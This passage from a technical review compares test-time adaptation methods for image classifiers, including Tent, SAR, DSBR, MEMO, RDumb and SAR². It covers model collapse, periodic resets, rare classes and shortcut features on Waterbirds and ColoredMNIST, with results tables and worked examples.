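The filter accounts for 15.7 of the 19.9 points that SAR gains over Tent. SAR's flat-minimum step needs a second gradient calculation, but only for images that pass the filter. On a ResNet-50, SAR took 115 seconds to process 50,000 images and Tent took 110.

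Researchers disagree about why the filter helps. SAR's designers use entropy to screen out images with large gradients. They rejected clipping the gradients because limits small enough to prevent collapse left the adapted model barely better than the source model. Nielen and colleagues, whose experiments cast doubt on large gradients as the cause of collapse, suggest that the filter works by removing images near the boundary between classes. Corruption has pushed many of these images to the wrong side, and excluding them leaves a gap in which the groups can separate.

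They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the filter offers little protection against confident mistakes, because images deep inside the wrong region have low entropy and pass through it. The filter also discards images that may contain useful information about the corruption, which matters when there are few images to learn from.

SAR can raise average accuracy and still lower accuracy on some corruptions. With images in class order, it raised the average accuracy of the group-normalized ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 37.2%. But it lowered accuracy on snow from 40.4% to 23.9% and on elastic stretching from 18.7% to 7.1%, with smaller losses on frost and defocus blur.

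On Nielen and colleagues' medical images, SAR had the opposite problem. It left the ResNet's average balanced accuracy unchanged on three of four datasets and the ViT's unchanged on all four. The recovery step may be responsible, because its reset threshold was chosen for 1,000 classes. Most of these tasks have two classes, so entropy can't exceed 0.69, and confident predictions may have repeatedly triggered resets.

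### Changing the loss

Filters limit which images contribute to the update, but researchers can also change the loss that the update minimizes. According to Nielen and colleagues, COME, a 2024 method for conservative entropy minimization, replaces the entropy loss with one based on a Dirichlet distribution and gives less weight to predictions with little evidence. A Dirichlet distribution describes both a set of probabilities and how well supported they are. Evidence of 7, 2 and 1 for three classes gives average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and so does evidence of 700, 200 and 100. The entropy of these averages is the same in both cases, although the second prediction has 100 times as much evidence.

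*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA with a consistency loss, which penalizes disagreement between two predictions for the same image. With a reset before each corruption, the full method reached 65.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a base-size vision transformer, compared with 65.6% for the consistency loss alone. The filter mainly reduced computation here, cutting the number of images in the backward pass from 50,000 to 32,364.

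*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR to SAR², which adds penalties for inequity and redundancy, the two warning signs the paper found in collapsing models.

Applying these penalties directly to a batch of images from a single class would make the model push similar images apart. To avoid this, SAR² stores an average feature vector for each predicted class and updates it as new images arrive. The penalties use all the stored averages, including those for classes missing from the current batch. This raised the ViT's average accuracy in the three settings above from 57.1% to 64.4%. On the ResNet, SAR² took 226 seconds for 50,000 images, about twice as long as Tent.

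### DSBR: equal weight for each predicted class

Neither entropy filtering nor a flatter minimum directly corrects prediction bias. Nielen and colleagues designed their rebalanced loss, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), to do so. It divides each image's entropy loss by the frequency of the predicted class:

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}\frac{H(x)}{K\,\hat P(\hat y(x))}$$

Here B is the batch size, K is the number of classes and P̂(ŷ) is the share of recent predictions that went to the class predicted for image x.

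Suppose a model with two classes labels 90 of 100 images as normal tissue and 10 as tumours. Each normal prediction has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56, and each tumour prediction has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.1), or 5. Each group therefore has a total weight of 50. In Tent's average, the normal predictions would have nine times the total weight of the tumour predictions.

This can reverse the direction of adaptation. In the earlier example of severe corruption, the model misclassified the borderline tumours, and entropy minimization pushed the shared offset further towards "normal". The model predicts "normal" for three quarters of those images, so DSBR gives them weights of 0.67 and gives the remaining tumour predictions a weight of 2:

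| Image | Logit after corruption | Tent's push | DSBR weight | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical normal | −7 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Borderline normal | −5 | −0.03 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| Borderline tumour | −1 | −0.20 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Typical tumour | 1 | +0.20 | 2 | +0.39 |
| Average | | −0.01 | | +0.06 |

The average push is now towards "tumour". Once the offset has risen by 1, the model classifies the borderline tumours correctly again, and the push stays positive until all the logits return to their clean values.

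The same thing seems to happen in real models. Under severe fog, DSBR had removed the initial bias towards a few classes by about batch 400. On the 20 hospital pairings, where Tent had barely improved the ResNet's average balanced accuracy, DSBR raised it from 87.4% to 96.5% and did not collapse in any pairing.

DSBR also did better than Tent in the June 2026 results on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The source models' accuracy was 31.4% for the group-normalized ResNet-50 and 39.8% for the ViT-B/16.

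| Test conditions | ResNet, Tent | ResNet, SAR | ResNet, DSBR | ViT, Tent | ViT, SAR | ViT, DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption, classes shuffled | 32.2% | 36.7% | 49.7% | 51.9% | 54.2% | 64.9% |
| One corruption, images in class order | 30.3% | 37.8% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 32.1% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 33.1% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| One image per batch | 30.8% | 35.8% | 41.6% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 58.2% |

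These scores are not directly comparable with those from other papers, because Nielen and colleagues obtained higher scores for the older methods than the original papers did. They traced the difference to installing the software with pip instead of conda.

DSBR runs at about the same speed as Tent and discards no images. Its one extra setting is its memory, the number of past batches that influence the estimated class frequencies. The results above use a long memory. With the shorter default, the ViT's accuracy on images in class order fell from 56.2% to 42.2%, because the recent batches contained so few classes. An operator would therefore need to know something about the order of the images before choosing the setting.

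### When a class really is rare

DSBR treats uneven predictions as a problem, but they may be correct. In a screening clinic, for example, most images may show healthy tissue.

Rebalancing does not force the model to predict each class equally often. The extra weight on tumour predictions is dangerous only when some of them are false alarms, because it reinforces those errors too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show tumours, and the model finds all 10 but also flags 20 healthy images. Tumour predictions make up 3% of the total, yet DSBR gives them half the weight. Because two thirds of them are wrong, the false alarms' share of the total weight rises from 2% to 33%.

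The problem is worse if the class is absent. With two classes, batches of 32 and the default memory, the first tumour prediction after a long run of healthy ones gets a weight of 160. The other 31 images have weights of about 0.5 each, so one false alarm supplies about nine tenths of the total weight in that update. How much the update changes the model also depends on the prediction's confidence. The hospital images were about half tumours, so testing on them could not reveal this risk. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency estimate can deteriorate when classes are imbalanced.

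Weerasinghe and colleagues studied streams in which most classes really are missing. Their logit-adjusted entropy adds the logarithm of each class's estimated frequency π_i to its logit z_i before computing entropy:

$$z_i' = z_i+\tau\ln\pi_i$$

The strength τ is 1 in most of their experiments. They estimate the frequencies by taking the square root of the number of predictions for each class in a batch, rescaling the results to add up to one, and averaging them over time.

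If a model with two classes makes 90 predictions for the common class and 10 for the rare one, the square roots are in a ratio of 3 to 1. The estimated frequencies are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the adjustment raises the common class's logit by ln 3, or 1.10, relative to the rare one. Applying the earlier formula for the entropy push gives:

| Original prediction | Log-odds of the common class | Ordinary push | Push with adjustment |
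|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently common | 3 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Slightly rare | −0.5 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Confidently rare | −3 | −0.14 | −0.21 |

The adjustment weakens the push from confident predictions of the common class and strengthens the push from confident predictions of the rare one. Both changes counteract the drift of the shared shift parameters towards the classes present in the stream. But the adjustment also pushes predictions that only slightly favour the rare class towards the common one. This is sensible if the rare class is truly rare, since many of these predictions will be mistakes, but it reinforces the model's bias if corruption has made it overpredict the common class.

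DSBR treats uneven predictions as a sign of bias, while logit-adjusted entropy treats them as information about the stream. It is impossible to tell which is right from the predictions alone, because a stream full of geysers and a model that mistakes fog for geysers can produce the same predicted class frequencies.

When only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared, logit adjustment raised Tent's average accuracy over all classes from 23.7% to 34.4% and cut the relative gap between Tent's peak and average accuracy from 64.2% to 4.7%. It also raised average accuracy from 25.9% to 29.4% for EATA and from 32.6% to 34.5% for SAR.

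On vision transformers, Weerasinghe and colleagues had to estimate the class frequencies for 100 steps before using them, because wrong early estimates could make the model collapse. The delay reduces random error in the estimates, but it doesn't remove a bias that was there from the start.

### Resetting after every image

A reset discards whatever the model has learned from the stream, including any harmful updates, and does not require estimating which predictions are right. MEMO takes this furthest by resetting the model after each image.

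MEMO makes many altered copies of an image, averages the model's predictions for them and minimizes the entropy of that average. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog for one copy, and the reverse for another. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is an even split, which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. The model can lower this loss only by making its predictions for the copies both consistent and confident. MEMO classifies the image with the updated weights, then restores the source weights because the model would otherwise overfit to that image.

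MEMO resets the model after each image, so errors can't build up and the order of the images makes no difference. But the model also can't use anything it learned from earlier images. In *Adapt in the Wild*, MEMO raised severity-5 accuracy from 18.0% to 24.0% for the batch-normalized ResNet-50, from 30.6% to 31.3% for the group-normalized one and from 29.9% to 39.1% for the ViT. But it lowered the group-normalized model's accuracy on defocus blur from 19.7% to 17.1%.

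With 64 copies per image, MEMO took 55,980 seconds for 50,000 images, or 1.1 seconds each. Tent took 110 seconds in total.

Resetting Tent after every batch also loses most of its benefit. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, Tent averaged 69.4% error at severity 5 when reset after every batch, compared with 57.4% when reset only between corruptions. Batch statistics alone had 68.5% error in the separate online evaluation described earlier, so almost none of the entropy step's gain remained.

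Frequent resets don't guarantee safety for every group either. MEMO lowered worst-group accuracy in the Waterbirds experiments described earlier. If a single update makes the model rely more on the background, resetting afterwards doesn't change the prediction already made for that image.

### RDumb: a reset every 1,000 steps

Press and colleagues looked for a reset interval that gives the model enough time to learn but not enough to collapse. Their method, RDumb, uses EATA's two filters and its weighting, but not its penalty on weight changes. It resets the model every 1,000 updates, or every 64,000 images with batches of 64.

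Resetting every 1,000 updates works because adaptation is fast. On four corruptions outside the main benchmark, EATA without its penalty reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, then declined more slowly than it had risen. Each reset therefore gives up only a short period of good performance. On the same four corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. The exact interval matters little as long as it isn't too short, but Press and colleagues needed labels to measure this.

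#### A stream long enough to reveal collapse

The usual test of long-term stability joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues found it too short and too uneven, since accuracy jumps whenever an easy corruption follows a hard one. They built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to fix both problems.

CCC applies two corruptions to each image. As one grows weaker in steps of a quarter of a severity level, the other grows stronger. Press and colleagues measured how hard each combination is by running a ResNet-50 without adaptation on more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths along which this model's accuracy stays roughly constant, at about 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each difficulty has nine streams of 7.5 million images, one for each pairing of three speeds of change with three orderings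 of the corruptions.

The table gives average accuracy with a ResNet-50:

| Method | 15 corruptions in turn | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics alone | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
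| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Some methods collapsed despite explicit protection against it. CoTTA, for example, learns from averaged predictions and returns a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step. SLR encourages the model to predict all classes equally often, yet its accuracy averaged 7.7% on CCC-Medium. Of the seven earlier methods that update weights, only EATA was more accurate than the source model at all three difficulty levels.

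EATA's filters alone scored higher than full EATA on the shorter stream, but their accuracy fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium, while full EATA, which adds the penalty, stayed at 35.4%. Reliability filtering is therefore not enough to prevent collapse over long use. Batch statistics alone never collapsed and beat Tent and CoTTA on every CCC difficulty, so they are a strong fallback when the images in each batch are varied.

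EATA's success did not extend to a vision transformer. On CCC-Medium, a ViT-B/16 was 42.0% accurate without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. Strengthening EATA's penalty for moving away from the source weights lowered accuracy further, to 27.8% at one and a half times the usual strength and 16.5% at twice the strength. One possible reason is that a very strong penalty makes each step overshoot the source weights instead of returning to them. The failure was not visible on the shorter stream, where EATA averaged 44.4% and the source model 40.1%.

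EATA's official code estimates the penalty from clean ImageNet validation images. Press and colleagues consider those images off limits at test time, so they used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead. This may have weakened EATA in their comparison, but a deployed system may not have clean images either.

#### What periodic resets cannot prevent

A reset limits how long damage lasts, but it can't stop the model from doing worse than the source model between resets. Under severe fog, Tent collapsed on the group-normalized ResNet within a few hundred batches, so a reset after 1,000 would have come too late to prevent it. RDumb's filters may slow such a collapse but don't rule it out.

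RDumb did worse than the source model in one of the tests, lowering a Swin transformer's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 9.3% to 8.0%. On the same stream, a ViT was 22.0% accurate without adaptation, 8.6% with EATA and 23.8% with RDumb. Across the nine networks tested on each difficulty, resets greatly reduced the number and size of failures, but an average over the stream can't show whether accuracy dipped before each reset.

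### Newer methods without resets

*Adapt in the Wild* recently tested, under demanding conditions, methods designed to remain stable on their own. The 15 corruptions came one after another at severity 5, and the images within each were sorted by class. The table compares average accuracy when the model was reset before each corruption with average accuracy when it was never reset from outside.

| Method | ResNet-50 (group), reset | ResNet-50 (group), no reset | ViT-B/16, reset | ViT-B/16, no reset |
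|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 30.6% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 22.0% | 0.4% | 47.3% | 2.3% |
| EATA | 31.6% | 23.1% | 49.9% | 15.7% |
| DeYO | 43.9% | 9.7% | 62.3% | 43.2% |
| ReCAP | 45.8% | 21.3% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| SAR | 37.2% | 27.4% | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| ROID | 39.5% | 39.6% | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| SAR² | 51.7% | 49.3% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

DeYO adds a check on whether a prediction depends on an object's shape, and ReCAP favours predictions that are far from every class boundary. Both did well when the model was reset before each corruption, but they did worse than the source model on the ResNet without resets. SAR also did worse than the source model there, even though its recovery step was available.

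ROID and SAR² avoided collapse on both models. ROID continually averages the adapted weights with the source weights, which works like a gradual reset, and it also corrects for uneven classes. Its results seem sensitive to the implementation. *Adapt in the Wild* reports 39.5% accuracy for ROID on a ResNet with images in class order, but Nielen and colleagues measured only 2.7% with the same type of ResNet and images also in class order.

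SAR² has the best results in this comparison. Without resets, it beat the source model on all 15 corruptions with the ViT and on 14 with the ResNet, where it lost only 0.1 points on brightness. That comes close to passing the second test of safety at this severity. But the comparison leaves out the mildest corruptions, where Tent usually does harm on CIFAR-10-C. The stream is also much shorter than CCC, and EATA's failure on the ViT shows that a method can look stable on 15 corruptions and still lose accuracy over millions of images. Periodic resets would be an easy precaution for SAR² and DSBR too, since restoring a few scales and shifts takes almost no time or memory.

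## What happens to groups that contradict a shortcut?

A model can avoid collapse and still become less accurate on one group of images. ImageNet-C has no group labels, so good results there, even over long streams, do not show whether a method passes the third test of safety. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* ran that test on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background behind a bird, and on ColoredMNIST, where it is the colour of a digit. It used a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and a ResNet-18 for ColoredMNIST, both with batch normalization and a batch size of 64.

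| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.16% | 64.90% | 63.40% | 20.05% |
| Tent | 82.95% | 54.14% | 57.06% | 9.80% |
| EATA | 82.38% | 52.38% | 60.81% | 17.98% |
| SAR | 82.60% | 53.41% | 58.37% | 12.36% |
| MEMO | 82.34% | 50.47% | 63.77% | 6.23% |
| SENTRY | 85.77% | 60.90% | 63.23% | 15.78% |

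SENTRY comes from domain adaptation. It judges how reliable an image is by whether the model's predictions agree across altered copies of it.

On Waterbirds, Tent changed average accuracy by only 0.21 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.76 points. The test set allows only 91 updates at this batch size, so a group can lose accuracy long before slow drift sets in. On ColoredMNIST, Tent halved worst-group accuracy to 9.80%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. The filters in EATA and SAR did not help on Waterbirds, where both methods scored slightly below Tent in the worst group. Only DeYO, the paper's own method, improved worst-group accuracy on either dataset.

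A second comparison, in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026), also found losses. It used the same types of network with a higher learning rate. Tent lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 54.99% on Waterbirds and from 20.14% to 8.99% on ColoredMNIST. This time it raised the Waterbirds average, from 81.81% to 83.63%.

### Confident mistakes

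Entropy minimization relies on confident predictions being mostly correct, but in the worst Waterbirds group they are not. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* divided that group's images into quarters by entropy and found that the most confident quarter was the least accurate. It also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Among extremely confident predictions, the correct ones depended mainly on the bird and the wrong ones more on the background.

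An entropy filter is therefore a poor safeguard here. With two classes, EATA's usual threshold of 0.4 ln C is 0.28 nats, so the filter accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 92%. In the worst group, such a strict filter tends to keep the images that the model is most likely to get wrong.

Mistakes alone do not explain the harm, though. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues found that EATA used 15.6% of the images in ColoredMNIST for updates, and the model had classified 68% of those correctly. On ImageNet-C, EATA used 11.7% of the images, and the model had classified 60% of those correctly. Yet EATA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C with every network they tested and lowered it on ColoredMNIST.

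Mistakes caused by a shortcut are probably more harmful because they all have the same source, so their updates add up. Mistakes caused by noise vary from image to image, and sharpening them can still help, as the earlier experiment without correct predictions showed.

### How an update strengthens a shortcut

A model with two features is enough to show the effect. The shape s is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background b is +1 for water and −1 for land. The model predicts "waterbird" if the logit s + 2b is positive, so the background counts twice as much as the shape.

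As in the earlier two-class calculation, an entropy step pushes the logit a by a·p(1−p). Each weight then changes by that amount times its feature. The table shows these changes for a learning rate of 1.

| Image | s | b | Logit | Prediction | Change in shape weight | Change in background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 3 | Right | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | Right | +0.14 | +0.14 |
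| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 | Wrong | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 1 | Wrong | −0.20 | +0.20 |

One adaptation step on an image of a waterbird on land changes the weights from (1, 2) to about (0.80, 2.20). The model now relies more on the background, and the image's logit moves from −1 to −1.39. The probability of the right answer drops from 27% to 20%.

Images whose shape and background agree raise the shape weight and the background weight by the same amount. The logit for a waterbird on land is the shape weight minus the background weight, so it does not change. The conflicting groups therefore remain misclassified, however many matching images arrive.

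In a batch with equal numbers of images from all four groups, the shape weight falls by 0.03 and the background weight rises by 0.17. If 90% of the images conflict with the shortcut, as in ColoredMNIST, the shape weight falls by 0.16 and the background weight rises by 0.19. The images that conflict with the shortcut, and so could reveal it, therefore strengthen it the most.

The outcome reverses if the model starts with the weights (2, 1). It then classifies every image correctly, and a step on an image of a waterbird on land changes the weights to (2.20, 0.80), which weakens the shortcut. So in this model, entropy minimization strengthens whichever feature already determines the prediction when the two conflict.

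Entropy does not distinguish the two cases. Both sets of weights give logits of ±3 on matching images and ±1 on conflicting ones, so the mean entropy is the same. Yet accuracy on an even mix of groups is 50% with one set and 100% with the other.

Real networks show the same ambiguity. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on images with severe zoom blur, one image per batch, changing only the random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Their test involved blur rather than a shortcut. The spread in accuracy is also a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods in single-run comparisons.

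#### The general condition

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* proves a more general result for linear classifiers with two classes. Let v(x) be the features of image x, θ the model's weights, and ŷ the predicted class, coded as +1 or −1. One entropy step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,\hat y\,v(x), \qquad C=\eta\,|a|\,p(1-p) > 0$$

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average features of the two true classes in the test data. The gap between their average logits is θ·(μ₊ − μ₋), so the step changes the gap by C ŷ v(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋). The paper defines an image as harmful if it shrinks the gap, which happens when

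$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-) < 0$$

In the Waterbirds test set, each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds. The class averages therefore differ only in shape, and in the two-feature model μ₊ − μ₋ is (2, 0). For the misclassified waterbird on land, ŷv is −1 × (1, −1), or (−1, 1). Its dot product with μ₊ − μ₋ is −2, so the image is harmful. For a waterbird on water, the dot product is +2.

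ColoredMNIST is a harder case because colour matches the class in only 10% of test images. Its class averages differ by (2, −1.6). Here, a misclassified image whose colour conflicts with its class scores −3.6, while a matching one scores only +0.4.

Even an update based on a correct prediction can be harmful. Suppose a digit has a matching colour but a faint shape, with a value of 0.5 instead of 1. The model classifies it correctly, but the product is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1.6 = −0.6. The update strengthens colour too much relative to shape.

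Confidence affects only C, the size of the step, and C is always positive, so no entropy threshold can guarantee that the images that pass it are harmless.

The proposition doesn't fully describe Tent, because it assumes a linear model whose weights can all change, whereas Tent adjusts scales and shifts inside a deep network. It also concerns the gap between class averages rather than the accuracy of each group. In the bird example, matching images count as harmless even though they don't help the conflicting groups. Nobody can compute the condition during use, because μ₊ and μ₋ depend on the true labels.

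### When entropy minimization removes a shortcut

In contrast, an older paper, *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020), proves that entropy minimization can drive a linear model's reliance on a shortcut to zero. The model uses both genuine features and shortcut features. The shortcut matches the label in training but is independent of it in the new data. The algorithm rescales the weights to a fixed length after each step, since the model could otherwise lower its entropy just by enlarging them.

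The proof requires that the genuine features form well-separated clusters, and that the source model is already fairly accurate on the new data and does not rely too heavily on the shortcut. Chen and colleagues found support for the theory in experiments with multi-layer networks on coloured digits and celebrity photographs.

They also describe two cases where entropy minimization fails. In the first, the model ignores the genuine features, so it can lower entropy only by giving the shortcut more weight. In the second, the model is right and nearly certain on most images but unsure about a few, for which it can use only the shortcut. The confident majority barely affects the update, so the uncertain few determine its direction, and adaptation can fail even when overall accuracy is high.

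*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* objects that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. That seems right for ColoredMNIST, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed at test time, so the two are not independent. Waterbirds does meet the independence condition, because its test set splits each class evenly between backgrounds, but it is doubtful whether the source model relies little enough on the background for the theorem to apply.

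The source model for ColoredMNIST classifies only 20% of the worst group correctly, which suggests that its predictions for that group usually follow colour rather than shape. The Waterbirds model classifies 65% of its worst group correctly, so its predictions seem to follow the bird more often than the background. Entropy minimization might therefore be expected to improve accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, but Tent lowers it by 11 points. Some of that loss may come from Tent's other change, the switch to batch statistics.

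### Batch statistics or the entropy step?

The two comparisons above do not include batch statistics alone. Zhao and colleagues did test them on Waterbirds in 2023. They report error rates for the worst group, which correspond to these accuracies:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Source model | 70.9% |
| Batch statistics alone | 61.9% |
| Tent, with a reset after each batch | 62.3% |
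| Tent, without resets | 75.8% |
| SAR, without resets | 65.4% |
| MEMO | 65.7% |

Using batch statistics lowered the worst group's accuracy by 9.0 points before any weights changed. That drop is more than half the size of the loss attributed to Tent in the other experiments. The entropy step then raised the group's accuracy by 13.9 points, leaving Tent 4.9 points above the source model.

Zhao and colleagues again used the true labels to choose Tent's settings, though they call this impractical, so the result shows what the entropy step can do with that help. They refer readers to an appendix for results with ordinary tuning, but it covers changes in class frequencies and normalization layers, not Waterbirds.

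The starting models also differ. The one Tent helped classified 70.9% of the worst group correctly before adaptation, compared with 64.90% and 62.90% in the two comparisons where Tent did harm. It was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. When a model gets more of the images that contradict the shortcut right, the entropy step starts from more correct predictions, so the source model and the use of labels could each explain why Tent helped. No published experiment changes one while holding the other fixed.

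SAR had the same help from labels and still scored 5.5 points below the source model. If the confident predictions in the worst group are the least accurate, SAR's entropy filter discards some of the group's most useful images, while Tent keeps them. SAR also computes its update steps differently, so the filter may not fully explain the lower score.

#### Why new statistics could hurt waterbirds on land

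The makeup of the training set may explain the harm from batch statistics. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) lists the training groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Only 26% of the training images have a water background, compared with half of the test images.

Consider a feature that is +1 for water and −1 for land. Its mean is −0.48 in training and 0 at test, and its standard deviation rises from 0.88 to 1. Normalization then gives:

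| Background | With training statistics | With test statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Water | +1.69 | +1.00 |
| Land | −0.59 | −1.00 |

With the training statistics, land is weak evidence for a landbird because most training images show land. The test statistics make land much stronger evidence, which hurts waterbirds on land. They also make water weaker evidence for a waterbird, which helps landbirds on water. If this happens in the real network, one conflicting group loses accuracy while the other gains, and the average may hardly change.

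That would fit the Waterbirds figures, but it is untested. The published comparisons give only average and worst-group accuracy. Accuracy for all four groups would show whether landbirds on water improved.

#### The two datasets compared

Results in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* give some further evidence that switching to batch statistics causes most of the drop in worst-group accuracy. Tent, EATA and SAR all make this switch in these networks, but they update on different images. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracies are still within 1.8 points of one another, about 11 to 13 points below the source model.

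EATA and Tent differ much more on ColoredMNIST, where EATA lost 2 points in the worst group and Tent lost 10, so at least 8 points of Tent's loss must come from its updates. On their version of the dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that batch statistics raised accuracy from 14.4% to 16.1%, while Tent scored 15.7%. No method they tested reached the 50% that guessing would give, even when tuned with labels.

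Batch statistics therefore probably cause most of the harm on Waterbirds, while the entropy step probably causes most of it on ColoredMNIST. An easy way to check this would be to add a baseline to the newer comparisons that uses batch statistics without the entropy step. Another would be to repeat the Waterbirds test on a layer-normalized model, where any harm must come from the updates.

Even on Waterbirds, batch statistics cannot be the only cause of the harm. When Zhao and colleagues ran MEMO with the stored statistics, it still lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.2 points. MEMO's loss differs from Tent's, so the result does not apply directly to Tent, but it shows that sharpening predictions can hurt this group even when normalization does not change.

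### Does average accuracy rise when groups lose?

Most of these results don't show a trade-off in which one group loses accuracy so that the average can rise. The comparisons in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* and by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues contain 16 results for earlier methods on the two datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell in all 16, and average accuracy also fell in 12. The average rose in the other four, which were one result each for SENTRY, Tent and SAR on Waterbirds and one for MEMO on ColoredMNIST.

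However, the average does not show how much accuracy shifts between groups. It appears to give each group equal weight. On ColoredMNIST, the source model averages 63.40%, with 20.05% accuracy in one of the two groups that conflict with the shortcut. Those two groups contain 90% of the test images, so if every image counted equally, the model would need more than 98% accuracy in the other conflicting group to reach that average. This is implausible for a model that relies on colour. With equal weight for each group, accuracy in the other conflicting group could be as low as 34%.

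On that reading, Tent's small change in average accuracy on Waterbirds hides gains in some groups. If the same group was worst before and after adaptation, that group lost 10.76 points while the other three gained a combined 9.9, about 3.3 each on average, which was not enough to offset the loss. On ColoredMNIST, Tent lowered the average by 6.34 points, more than the loss in one group can account for, so the other groups also lost accuracy overall.

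Whether a trade-off appears can depend on how group accuracies are averaged. A hypothetical model that is 98% accurate on both matching Waterbirds groups, 75% on landbirds on water and 65% on waterbirds on land has an average of 84.0% if each group counts equally. If groups are weighted by their share of the training data, the average is 96.7%, because the conflicting groups make up only 5% of that data. The difference in weighting may explain why the ordinary ResNet-50 in the introduction to Waterbirds had a much higher average than the source models above, although its worst-group accuracy was lower.

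The two averages can move in opposite directions. If adaptation raised the invented model's accuracy by 1 point in each matching group and lowered it by 10 points in each conflicting group, the training-weighted average would rise by 0.4 points and the equal-weight average would fall by 4.5.

The harm seems avoidable even when the model adapts. Tent with label-based tuning and DeYO both raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by changing the same kinds of weights. Better scales and shifts evidently exist, but minimizing entropy alone does not reliably find them.

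### Corruption and shortcuts together

A different trade-off would be between tasks, where Tent might recover accuracy under noise but lose it on groups that contradict a shortcut. The evidence for this comes from separate datasets and source models. Nguyen Phuong et al. and Shamsi et al. both test corruptions on ImageNet-C and shortcuts on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST. There seems to be no published test of entropy-based adaptation on corrupted images with shortcut groups, although both problems would occur at once in images from a wildlife camera in fog.

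The closest experiment tests training methods rather than adaptation. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) built a "Corrupted Waterbirds" dataset by cropping and heavily blurring 5% of the bird images. Its accuracy figures exclude the two groups in which the bird was corrupted and the background suggested the wrong class, because those images contain nothing that identifies the right class. A test of adaptation would need milder corruption that leaves the bird recognizable but harder to see.

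The existing results do not show which effect would be larger. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, batch statistics more than doubled accuracy on the hardest corruption but lowered worst-group accuracy by 9 points on clean Waterbirds. On foggy bird photographs, the gain from correcting the fog could easily exceed the loss from the changed mix of backgrounds. Accuracy might then be higher for every group than with the unadapted model, even if the gap between groups widened.

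Corruption could also make a safe model unsafe. The two-feature model with weights (2, 1) normally classifies a waterbird on land correctly, with a logit of 1. Suppose blur weakens the shape feature to 0.4 but leaves the background feature unchanged, because water and forest are still recognizable when blurred. The logit becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the model predicts "landbird". An entropy step then lowers the shape weight by 0.02 and raises the background weight by 0.05, which strengthens the shortcut, whereas updates on clear images would have weakened it.

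A suitable experiment would apply several corruptions to the Waterbirds test set at all five severities and compare each group's accuracy under the source model, batch statistics alone and Tent. If the reasoning above is right, Tent should do the most harm where a corruption hides the birds more than the backgrounds.

Future experiments should also vary the source model. The adaptation experiments so far began with models that classified 63% to 71% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly. Some training methods reach much higher accuracy on this group. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 89.0% for a ResNet-50. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports over 90% for a method based on vision-language models, even when the background matched the class in every training image. If entropy minimization strengthens whichever feature already has the most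 influence on the prediction, adapting such a model could be much safer, at least while the birds remain visible.

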